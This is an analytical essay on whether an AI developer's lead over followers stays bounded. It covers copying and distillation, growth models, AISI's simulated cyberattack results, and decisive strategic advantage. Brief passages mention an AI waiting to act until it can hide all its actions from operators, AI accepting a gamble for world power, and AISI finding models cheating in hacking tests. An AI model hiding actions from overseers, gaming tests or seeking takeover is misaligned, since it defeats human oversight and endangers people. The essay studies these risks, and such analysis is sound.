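### How knowledge reaches a follower

Epoch AI's newsletter discusses whether developers with little compute could close a tenfold gap by finding better algorithms themselves, copying the leaders' algorithms or using the leaders' models. It argues that their own algorithmic discoveries are unlikely to give them an advantage, because leaders have more compute for testing ideas at scale and pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices.

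Copying lets followers catch up faster. After OpenAI released o1, the first full reasoning model, several developers released their own within months, some using several times less compute. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and once one company has shown that something is possible, others put effort into it. But the leader can copy from the follower too, especially if the follower publishes its models. Even a follower that knew the recipe on the day of release would need a new training run, which Epoch puts at around three months, close to the shortest measured lags. Copying also doesn't remove the need for research compute, since MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

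The third route, distillation, needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of output were enough to pass on the abilities of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to smaller "student" models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Smaller students gain less. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. The follower must still supply the compute for learning to act over long tasks, which usually takes a lot of trial and error.

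Once released models can do research, the follower could gain far more from using them than from imitating their answers. Suppose the leader's system trains a better one, which then trains a third that is better still. A fast follower that rents the third system can use it to build a fourth without having paid to develop the first two. On this argument, recursive self-improvement does not secure a lead, because the leader sells the systems that followers use to catch up. A leader could forbid customers to use its systems for competing research, but it is unclear how it would enforce the ban.

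The usual reply is that the leader will keep its best systems to itself and sell weaker or narrower ones, or finished products. It could also limit how much each customer may use. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors can't train on it. Selective access is also now common. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, but only approved organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedicine can use Mythos. The restriction is meant to prevent misuse, and competitors can still buy Fable. This is evidence that a leader can choose its customers, but not that it has shut out its rivals.

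If the leader sells its system, the equations use the release date in place of the follower's own automation date. In the six-month example with σ = 0.71, if the leader waits three months and then sells the system that automated its research, the peak gap falls from 4.6 to 2.7. An old version would be enough, because the speed ceiling means the follower would gain little from a better one. With σ above 1, every newer version would be useful to the follower, and the leader would have more reason to withhold it.

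A leader that keeps its best models secret gives up the revenue that pays for chips, unless investors replace it, and would lose its advantage at once if its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were stolen. Secrecy would also make the public measurements useless, because the index could show a steady four-month lag while the real lag grew. Epoch's table already lists one unreleased Google DeepMind system, an AI mathematician, without a score.

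### Adding catch-up to the growth equation

Knowledge flow can enter the equations as a bonus to the follower's research. Suppose its growth rate is multiplied by the capability ratio raised to a power φ (phi), so that a follower twice as far behind learns 2^φ times as fast from the same effort. With s constant, the two growth rates are

$$g_L = c\,K_L^{\lambda}A_L^{\lambda s-\beta}, \qquad g_F = c\,K_F^{\lambda}A_F^{\lambda s-\beta}\left(\frac{A_L}{A_F}\right)^{\phi}$$

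The gap stops changing when they are equal, which happens at a capability ratio of

$$k^{\,\lambda/(\beta+\phi-\lambda s)}$$

Without copying, φ is 0 and this is the long-run ratio derived earlier. The gap is bounded whenever φ is greater than λs − β, even if AI labour can fully replace compute. With r = 1.2 and λ = 1, β is 0.83, so when σ is above 1 and s is 1, φ only has to exceed 0.17. At that threshold, copying would have to make a follower at half the leader's level learn about 12% faster. At r = 2, the threshold is 0.5 and the follower would have to learn 41% faster. Both developers may still accelerate without limit while the gap between them stays bounded.

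The table shows the long-run ratio for a leader with ten times the follower's compute, at r = 1.2 and λ = 1.

| φ | σ below 1 | σ = 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1,000 | no bound |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 16 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 16 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The ratio of 16, which appears three times, could result from scarce compute and no copying, or from plentiful substitutes and a lot of copying. The formula contains only the difference between φ and λs, so even a perfectly accurate measurement of the long-run gap cannot distinguish a research bottleneck from copying. This is the main reason the short gaps of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence for a low σ.

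Copying also lowers the temporary peak in the gap. In the earlier example with σ above 1, the leader was 80 times ahead when the follower automated after six months. If φ is 0.5, the follower reaches the same software level after about three months, when the leader is 7 times ahead. If φ is 1, it takes a little over two months and the leader is 3.7 times ahead. These figures assume that the follower can learn from software the leader is currently using. If the leader kept its systems internal, φ would fall when the follower needs it, and the follower could copy only through staff moves, leaks and theft.

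### Has AI research widened the gap, and how would anyone know?

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap's growth from 3 to 4 months between October 2025 and May 2026 as a slight widening. AI did more of the leaders' research over the same period, but the change is too small to attribute to anything. By the earlier estimate, a fourfold speed-up for the leader's engineers raises its research effort about 1.6-fold if σ is 1. If λ is also 1 and software otherwise triples yearly, the leader would gain about 2 extra index points in six months over a follower that got no help from AI. Real followers use AI too, and the uncertainty in each score is several times larger than 2 points. In its April 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI wrote that the gains from AI-run research might be noticeable but were not yet game-changing. It expected them to widen the gap within a few years, even if the ratio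 of the leaders' compute to the followers' stayed fixed.

The chip gap is also changing, although Epoch AI weakly guesses that the overall chip ratio between American and Chinese companies has stayed about the same. It expects little narrowing for two or three years because of export controls and slow chip production in China. If k rises while AI takes over research, either change could explain a wider capability gap.

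The leader's speed is more informative than the gap. It depends mainly on s, the response of research to extra labour, and little on φ, because the leader has few ideas to borrow from the developers behind it. As AI labour grows, the leader's progress should level off if σ is well below 1. If σ is near or above 1, progress should keep speeding up, and followers should stay close behind for as long as they can copy the leader.

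| What to watch | If compute is the bottleneck | If copying holds the gap down |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier progress as AI labour grows at constant compute | Speeds up, then levels off | Keeps speeding up |
| The follower's lag after the leader stops releasing its best systems | Grows, then settles at a level set by compute | Keeps growing |
| Two followers with equal compute, one without access to the leader's models | Similar progress | The one without access falls behind |

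Testing the middle row requires measurements of unreleased systems. Public data could be enough to test the last row if some countries or companies lose access to leading models while others with similar compute keep it. This test would still be noisy, because distillation helps somewhat even when compute is the bottleneck.

Differences between abilities are weaker evidence. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) objects to treating the gap as one distance because that hides which capabilities lag. If copying matters most, followers should be closest on short tasks, where a leader's answers show how to do the work, and furthest behind on long tasks that need trial and error. The lags AISI reports, four months on single tasks and seven on long attacks, fit that pattern, but longer tasks may also need more compute to learn.

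The frontier has so far advanced at a steady 14 points a year. If software progress had doubled in speed while training compute kept growing as before, the rate would have risen to about 20 points a year. The steady rate is mild evidence against a strong feedback loop and is consistent with a tight compute bottleneck. It is equally consistent with AI having done too little of the research for the effect to show, since coding took at most 1% of OpenAI's research compute at the start of 2026 and a new system takes months to train and release.

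## Translating a capability ratio into what each side can do

In the six-month example, the leader's software level peaks at 4.6 times the follower's. How much better the leader performs depends on the task. On a long task that a single mistake can ruin, the leader might succeed half the time and the follower almost never. On a task that both already do well, or one that has to wait for a permit, customers might not notice any difference.

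### Long chains of steps

If a task has 32 steps that must all go right, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, the probability of finishing is $p^{32}$. A system that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes 3.4% of the time. At 97% it finishes 38% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72% of the time. Although 90% and 99% look like similar scores on a test of single steps, the better system finishes the whole task 21 times as often because it makes a tenth as many mistakes per step.

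The value of a lead therefore depends on how often the follower fails. The table is an illustration based on the assumption that a system's failure rate at each step is inversely proportional to its software level, so a leader 4.6 times ahead fails 1/4.6 as often. The true relationship probably differs from task to task.

| Follower's failure rate per step | Follower finishes | Leader finishes |
|---|---|---|
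| 50% | 1 time in 4 billion | 3% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 10% | 3% | 49% |
| 3% | 38% | 81% |
| 1% | 72% | 93% |

The difference in success rates is largest, at 46 percentage points, when the follower fails one step in ten. The task is nearly impossible for both developers if the follower fails half its steps, and both can usually do it if the follower fails one step in a hundred. A modest ratio produces an all-or-nothing result only when the task is too hard for the follower but not for the leader.

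### A simulated attack on a company network

The 32-step attack in AISI's tests takes place on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

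The chain formula fits these results fairly well. If every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies about 97.6%, or about half the failure rate. At these rates, Opus 4.6 would finish 21% of its runs and Mythos Preview 46%, somewhat more than the 0 in 10 and 3 in 10 that AISI observed. Some steps are probably much harder than others, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

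In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although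 The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* had reported that Sol did best on The Last Ones.

The difference between Sol and Astra was smaller on separate tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's tests in which models had to attack current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Sol succeeded at 14% of the easy tasks and Astra at 63%. On the medium tasks, Sol succeeded at 15% and Astra at 30%.

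Both simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-run real one. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines but no staff watching for intruders. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects passwords. The network was small, had no cloud services, and its software patches dated from before September 2026. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking tests, which may have raised some earlier scores.

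AISI thinks better tools, larger budgets or a human operator could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

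### When more copies can replace a better system

With the same chips, a leader with better software can run either more copies of a system as good as the follower's or a better system. A follower with spare chips can respond by running more copies of its own system. The table shows how many runs a weaker system would need to match one run of the 99% system on the 32-step task. In the last column, the system can check each step and repeat it until it works.

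| Success rate per step | Runs needed to match the 99% system | Average number of step attempts with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 32 |
| 97% | 3 | 33 |
| 90% | 37 | 36 |
| 50% | 5.5 billion | 64 |
| 0% on any one step | Impossible | Impossible |

If a system notices each mistake as it makes it, it needs only twice as many attempts with a 50% success rate per step as with a 99% rate. If the 50% system finds out only at the end that it has failed, it needs billions of runs. Extra copies also help only when one success is enough and failures do little harm. If the first failed attack alerts the defenders and they close the way in, a system with a 90% success rate per step still has only a 3% chance of completing the attack, however many copies it has.

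Running extra copies of a model can be very cheap. AISI estimates that a full run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 70 V4-Pro runs cost as much as one Opus run. If V4-Pro had a 3% chance of finishing each run, it would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 70 runs. If its chance per run were one in 10,000, that would fall to less than 1%.

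AISI's results don't show which case applies. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, but AISI can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a particular skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model can't succeed. Opus 4.6's 10 failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 26% per run.

Splitting the same compute among many short attempts may also achieve nothing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Thirty copies with a million tokens each would all have run out before finishing.

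### Trading training compute for inference compute

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. A follower that can't afford to train as good a model as the leader's may be able to make up for it by letting its model work longer on each task. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied several techniques for this and estimated that 10 to 100 times more inference compute could replace roughly a tenfold difference in training compute.

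*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the AI risk research institute MIRI, compares two models on the GPQA science questions. The model trained with a tenth of the other's compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the larger model reached with 111,300. The follower could therefore match the leader's score, but if each token took the same compute on both models, it could answer only about a fourteenth as many questions with the same chips. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* similarly points out that a developer can run fewer copies at once when each copy needs more inference.

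The trade may be better for the follower when the alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes Toby Ord's comparison, based on mathematics competition scores. Using 100 times more inference raised a model's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The post's author doubts that the comparison supports strong conclusions, because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis.

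*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, caps how much extra inference can make up for a weaker model. In one of its examples, the maximum is 100 times more inference, which raises effective compute by a factor of ten. If the same relationship holds for smaller gaps, a follower would need about 21 times the leader's inference per task to make up for a ratio of 4.6. Under this cap, the follower could not make up for the ratio of 270 that the six-month head start can produce when σ is 1.

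More chips help the leader in both training and inference. In an example from Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, doubling either training or inference compute doubles output, so doubling both would quadruple it. Epoch AI says developers can often trade one kind of compute for the other over a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside that range.

In AISI's tests on hacking tasks, raising the best models' budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of expert work to 14. Task length had earlier been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, model improvements would take about 13 months to produce the same sevenfold gain. By these figures, a follower six months behind would need about four times as many tokens as the leader to complete tasks of the same length.

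That is probably too optimistic for the follower, because AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. *Scattered Forest Search* (2024) found the opposite when models searched through many candidate programs, with weaker models such as GPT-3.5 gaining more than stronger ones. A likely explanation is that the stronger models had little left to gain on those tasks, whereas the longest hacking tasks leave plenty of room for improvement.

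*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives similar limits from a mathematical model. Extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy enough and the system can judge its answers well, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. A follower can therefore use inference to catch up on routine tasks that are easy to check, but it will struggle on the difficult ones where the leader's better system matters most.

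The capacity to run copies is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A task that requires too many copies today may be feasible a year later.

### When extra capability adds little

Extra capability helps little once a system already does a task well. At 99.9% success per step, a system finishes the 32-step task 97% of the time, so no improvement can add more than about 3 percentage points. A leader ten times better than that system would have almost no advantage on this task.

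There is little direct evidence of flattening. When AISI gave models more inference compute on HealthBench, a test of their answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, though a better model might still have scored higher. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a system can check its own work, as in coding, and little where feedback is weak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that a plateau can come from the test's limits on time or number of turns.

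Other tasks involve waiting for people, materials or consent. Suppose a factory takes 3 months to design and 21 months to get permits, buy materials and build. A leader that designs 4.6 times as fast finishes in 21.7 months instead of 24, only 10% sooner. Even instant design would save only 3 months. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political and regulatory constraints could also substantially slow the use of AI, even after the technical conditions for accelerating progress are met.

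The same capability ratio may help an attacker more than a defender. An attacker doesn't need permission from the people it attacks, whereas defenders are more likely to have to wait for someone to approve a security update, install it and check that nothing stops working.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. The software feedback loop needs only narrow capability, so a leader's software could improve faster and faster while its systems became only slightly better at most other work.

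How far software gains carry over can be written as η (eta), the percentage by which broad capability rises when the software level rises by 1%. If η is constant, broad capability accelerates whenever software does. But η may fall as software improves, for example because the leader has little data about other kinds of work. Suppose that the follower's software level and broad capability are both 1, and that η equals $A^{-1/2}$. Broad capability is then

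$$C_2 = e^{\,2(1-A^{-1/2})}$$

A leader with 4.6 times the follower's software level has 2.9 times its broad capability. At 270 times the software level, it has 6.5 times the broad capability, and no software lead can raise that ratio above 7.4. The value of η is arbitrary, but the example shows how an unlimited lead in software can produce a limited lead in everything else.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for broad acceleration is that the total elasticity from the earlier section, plus the percentage change in η for each 1% rise in A, is above 1. In the earlier example with σ well above 1, the total elasticity is 1.17. If η falls by 0.5% for each 1% rise in A, the sum is 0.67, so software progress accelerates while broad progress slows.

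A narrow lead can still be dangerous, because it could include the ability to break into computers. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include tasks that are easy to check, such as much of mathematics and coding. Hacking probably belongs with them, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked. AISI also finds that extra compute helps most in coding, hacking and mathematics. However, a narrow lead would earn the leader less than a broad one, leaving less money to spend on chips.

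The authors describe this division as a strong simplification. Gains in narrow tasks may eventually spill over into other work.

### Why a temporary peak can matter more than the long-run ratio

With equal compute and σ at 0.71, the long-run capability ratio is 1. A six-month head start can still matter if an attack or a product needs only a brief advantage, so the table shows how long the leader in the six-month example stays above a given ratio. Times are in months after the leader automates its research.

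| Ratio needed | Leader reaches it | Leader falls below it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 months | 11.4 months | 11 months |
| 3 | 1.9 months | 7.7 months | 5.8 months |
| 4 | 4.0 months | 6.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 5 | Never | – | None |

If the leader also has twice the compute, the ratio stays above 3 for about 22 months before settling at 2.3. The leader could do a task that requires a ratio of 3 during those months, but not in the long run.

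Whether the time is long enough depends on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that pace, a leader could make more than 100 attempts one after another in 2.4 months, and it could run many at once. A new chip plant takes years to build, longer than any period in the table. Even with enough time, a leader may be deterred from acting by a follower that can retaliate.

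Some of what a leader gains from a capability gap lasts after the gap closes. A leader that used its advantage to steal files still has them after the follower catches up, and a customer on a five-year contract may not switch when a rival's product becomes just as good. A leader that only sells a better product from month to month loses its advantage as soon as the follower matches that product.

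The peak also has to come at the right level of capability. Suppose the follower fails 10% of steps on the day it automates, and failure rates again fall in proportion to software improvement. On that day, the leader finishes the 32-step task 49% of the time and the follower 3%. Eighteen months later, the rates are 84% and 79%. If the leader only becomes able to do a harder task at that point, the follower will be able to do it soon afterwards.

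Defenders can use a temporary lead too. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before open-weight models give others similar hacking ability without safeguards. Haigh, citing a lag of 4 to 6 months, expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. He advises organisations to install security updates within hours and to replace internet-facing systems that they can't update. Replacing old systems could easily take longer than six months.

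## Judging whether a bounded lead is decisive against a rival

A leader with ten times the follower's capability might break into every company network in a rival country and still be unable to govern the country. Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage is complete world domination, and the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry suggests that the holder may also need to be safe from every existing or future attack. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how AI could produce such an advantage, uses a lower standard that is easier to apply. Under it, an actor has a decisive advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and could plausibly bring itself to do so. Willingness matters because a weapon gives no decisive advantage to an owner who would never use it. The essay's example is a germ that kills 99%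 of people, which a terrorist group might release but a democracy would not.

### From one runaway project to a short lead

Bostrom compares the gap between competing technology projects, usually a few months to a few years, with the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If that transition takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will be going through it at the same time. Bostrom thought that a transition of months or years could produce either outcome.

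A small project would need an enormous productivity gain to dominate by output alone. KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of a chapter by Bostrom, includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even a gain of that size would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Another participant objected that the team could steal what it needed or go after a few targets, such as the strongest armies. Christiano thought that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it take everyone else's.

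More broadly, he expects takeoff to be gradual. He thinks that before anyone builds an AI system powerful enough to take over, someone will build a slightly worse one with almost as much effect. He therefore expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it doubles within a single year. By the time the leader had an overwhelmingly powerful system, rivals would have strong systems of their own and defences built with them.

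In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky disputes that a slightly worse technology has almost as much effect. He argues that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the impact. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained little that was new and still broke the trend in playing strength. An AI system that can hide only 95% of its actions from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide all of them before it acts.

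*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI can improve for years while it is too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output. Suppose an AI sector worth 1% of output quadruples every year and everything else grows by 3%. Total output then rises by 6% in the first year and 14% in the second, and it more than doubles in the fourth. Christiano's four-year doubling still comes before the one-year doubling, but only just, and it would give rivals little warning.

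The hacking results described earlier give each side something, since models improved abruptly on one long simulated attack and less sharply on separate tasks.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, and argued that one project could still win with a lead of ordinary length. He thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. A lead worth as much as those 30 years should then take three years if progress runs 10 times as fast, or about four months if it runs 100 times as fast. A project could build such a lead by using everyone's public discoveries and keeping its own discoveries secret. He put the chance that some project would be able to gain a decisive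 advantage this way at 30% or more.

Christiano answered that such secrecy costs too much revenue. If rivals' revenue triples every year, the spending power of a project with a fixed grant would fall, relative to theirs, to a ninth of its starting level after two years. Kokotajlo replied that investors could cover the loss for several years, and that a government could fund a secret project by taxing everyone else's growth.

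He later realised himself that he had also overlooked how leads measured in time shrink when everyone's research speeds up. A hoard of 100 ideas is a one-year lead if rivals discover 100 ideas a year, but only a five-week lead if they discover 1,000. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called the original argument wrong and concluded that keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He made an exception for a company that does perhaps 30% of the important research itself. He still believes that a 30-year lead was enough to be decisive after industrialisation and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common today.

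The correction makes the capability ratio a better guide than months, but a small ratio can still be dangerous. If productivity grew by 2% a year, which is generous for the nineteenth century, a 30-year lead gave an average ratio of only 1.8. Kokotajlo's examples show that this average can hide large gaps in particular technologies. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after steamships with iron hulls arrived. However, a country with a 30-year lead also had 30 years to build the ships. A leader with the same ratio but only a six-month head start would have the designs but few of the ships.

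### What better weapons are worth against larger numbers

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how quality trades against numbers in a battle. Let x and y be the numbers of fighters on two sides. Each fighter on the first side destroys a enemies per day, and each on the second destroys b:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -b\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -a\,x$$

Multiply the first equation by 2ax and the second by 2by, then subtract:

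$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(ax^2 - by^2\right) = -2abxy + 2abxy = 0$$

The quantity $ax^2 - by^2$ therefore stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, y reaches zero first and the first side wins. Each side's strength is its quality times the square of its numbers, because extra fighters both add fire and spread the enemy's fire over more targets. A side outnumbered three to one needs fighters more than nine times as good to win.

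| Quality ratio | Largest enemy force it can beat, relative to its own | Losses against an equal force | Losses against a force three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 29% | Defeat |
| 4.6 | 2.1 | 12% | Defeat |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5% | 68% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.5% | 5% |

The leader's losses depend heavily on whether the followers unite. A leader with ten times the quality of three rivals, each its own size, loses 16% of its force in total if it fights them one after another and 68% if they combine.

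Tenfold better software need not make each unit ten times as good, since a drone with a better pilot still has the same battery and explosive charge. Software can add more strength when it determines the number of units. If a tenfold improvement lets the leader run ten times as many units on the same chips, strength in the formula rises a hundredfold. If each unit has to be built in a factory, better software can only improve the units the leader already has.

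The square law assumes that everyone can shoot at everyone and that the survivors always find new targets. If both sides fire blindly into an area, losses depend on the size of both forces, and the same method gives a linear law in which strength is quality times numbers. A side outnumbered three to one then needs only three times the quality to be evenly matched. A narrow pass has a similar effect because only a few fighters can meet at once. Ammunition is another limit, because a plane with six missiles can destroy at most six older planes, however good it is. But if the weaker side's weapons can't damage the stronger side's at all, b is zero and numbers don't matter.

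Even where the law holds, it covers only the battle, and the winner may still need many people to hold the territory. It also counts losses only in fighters, so it is useless for nuclear war, where one surviving weapon can destroy a city.

### Neutralising a nuclear force

A country deters a nuclear attack if enough of its own weapons would survive to punish the attacker. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists ways an attacker could overcome this deterrent. The attacker could kill the leaders who would order retaliation, destroy every launcher (including those on submarines), or stop the missiles and shelter its population. Deterrence also fails if the victim's leaders would refuse to retaliate or the attacker's leaders don't care how many of their own people die.

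The table shows how thorough the attacker has to be if each of the follower's warheads has the same independent chance of surviving the first strike and then getting past missile defences.

| Follower's warheads | At least one arrives if each has a 10% chance | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | Nearly certain | 63% | 10% |
| 600 | Nearly certain | 99.8% | 45% |
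| 1,500 | Nearly certain | Nearly certain | 78% |

Making a leader's combined attack and defence ten times as good moves the leader one column to the right, which could be decisive against a rival with 20 warheads. Against 600 warheads, the leader would need a hundredfold improvement on the first column just to bring the chance of retaliation slightly below 50%.

Real failures aren't independent. One submarine that the leader missed could carry dozens of warheads, while one flaw in a command network could disable many launchers. A software attack on command systems is therefore the most plausible way for a bounded lead to prove decisive, and it needs no factories. But the leader couldn't fully rehearse it without risking discovery, and the follower may have prepared for the loss of its command. British submarines, for example, carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if an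 attack destroys the government.

Missile defence takes much longer. If an interceptor stops a warhead half the time, the leader needs ten per warhead to let only 0.1% through, or 6,000 against 600 warheads. If better software raises the success rate to 90%, the leader needs three per warhead, or 1,800. At 100 interceptors a month, production alone would take 18 months, while in the six-month example the leader's software ratio stays above 3 for less than six months. The follower could also watch the construction and add warheads or decoys.

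The closest precedent is the period when only the United States had practical atomic weapons, which *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* dates from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. Senior American officers argued for a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower balked at the number of deaths. Participants in KatjaGrace's discussion disagreed about whether such a war would have worked. One thought the United States could have gained control of the world by quickly attacking Soviet cities, then dropping more bombs as factories made them. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had already lost much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42 and recovered. A third cited Bostrom's point that human leaders would probably refuse a 50% chance of world power if the other outcome was destruction, but an AI system with different goals might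 accept it.

Analysts differ most about whether superintelligence is comparable to earlier weapons. In Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a country can offset a lag in stealth or hypersonic missiles with strengths elsewhere, but that superintelligence will give its owners "complete dominance". *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* summarises a strategy paper that takes AI-enabled superweapons seriously, including drone swarms, new electromagnetic pulse weapons and decisive cyber weapons. That paper still expects rivals to sabotage a leading AI project before it gets that far, since data centres are vulnerable to hacking and bombing. *counter considerations on ai arms races* treats the claim that any AI technology could give a modern superpower a decisive advantage as a premise that needs its own defence.

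*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* also lists the usual doubts. A new weapon may need power and physical experiments as well as intelligence, and armed forces may struggle to use it or find that it fails outside the laboratory. These doubts are strongest when the ratio is bounded and temporary. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists facing a rival with nothing comparable, but a follower at a ratio of ten already has automated scientists or will have them within months.

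### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might also win without attacking anyone. Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their shares of world output. If AI can do both the thinking and the physical work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, and growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. Davidson uses the curve

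$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is starting output and k is a constant, unrelated to the compute ratio. The growth rate is kY, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose one bloc has 60% of world output and grows at 3% a year, while the other has 40% and grows at 2%. The larger bloc's share reaches 69% after 20 years, 86% after 30 and 98% after 33. Under this formula, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite soon afterwards, so something would have to stop this growth. Davidson notes that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with most of the world's economy.

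A lead in AI can have a similar effect without any acceleration. Suppose output is proportional to the stock of machines, and the leader's AI is ten times as capable as the follower's, which makes each of its machines 1.5 times as productive. If both invest the same share of output and the follower grows at 10% a year, the leader grows at 15%. The capability ratio stays at ten, but the leader's share of output keeps rising. Starting from a quarter of the world economy, the leader reaches half after 22 years and 90% after 66. If robots built by robots made both economies grow six times as fast, it would reach half in less than 4 years and 90% in about 11.

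This result disappears if scarce workers or land cause diminishing returns to extra machines. In the standard growth model, with one third of income going to machines, the same 1.5-fold advantage eventually makes the leader's output only 1.8 times that of an otherwise equal follower. A constant capability ratio therefore gives the leader a rising share only if it raises the growth rate of output, not just its level. Sytsma similarly distinguishes convergence in AI capabilities from convergence in incomes, since two countries can build equally good models and use them on very different scales.

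Davidson considers four objections:

- *Trade.* A country with 25% of world output can't outgrow the rest if the other 75% trade with one another and grow as a bloc. It needs more than half. Davidson finds this plausible for the United States. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and by his estimate a similar gain would take America from about 25% to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.
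- *Self-sufficiency.* No country makes everything it needs, and the chip supply chain is the clearest case. Cutting off trade might reduce output threefold for everyone in the short run. Davidson thinks a leader could decouple gradually, or accept a brief loss if growth had become very fast.
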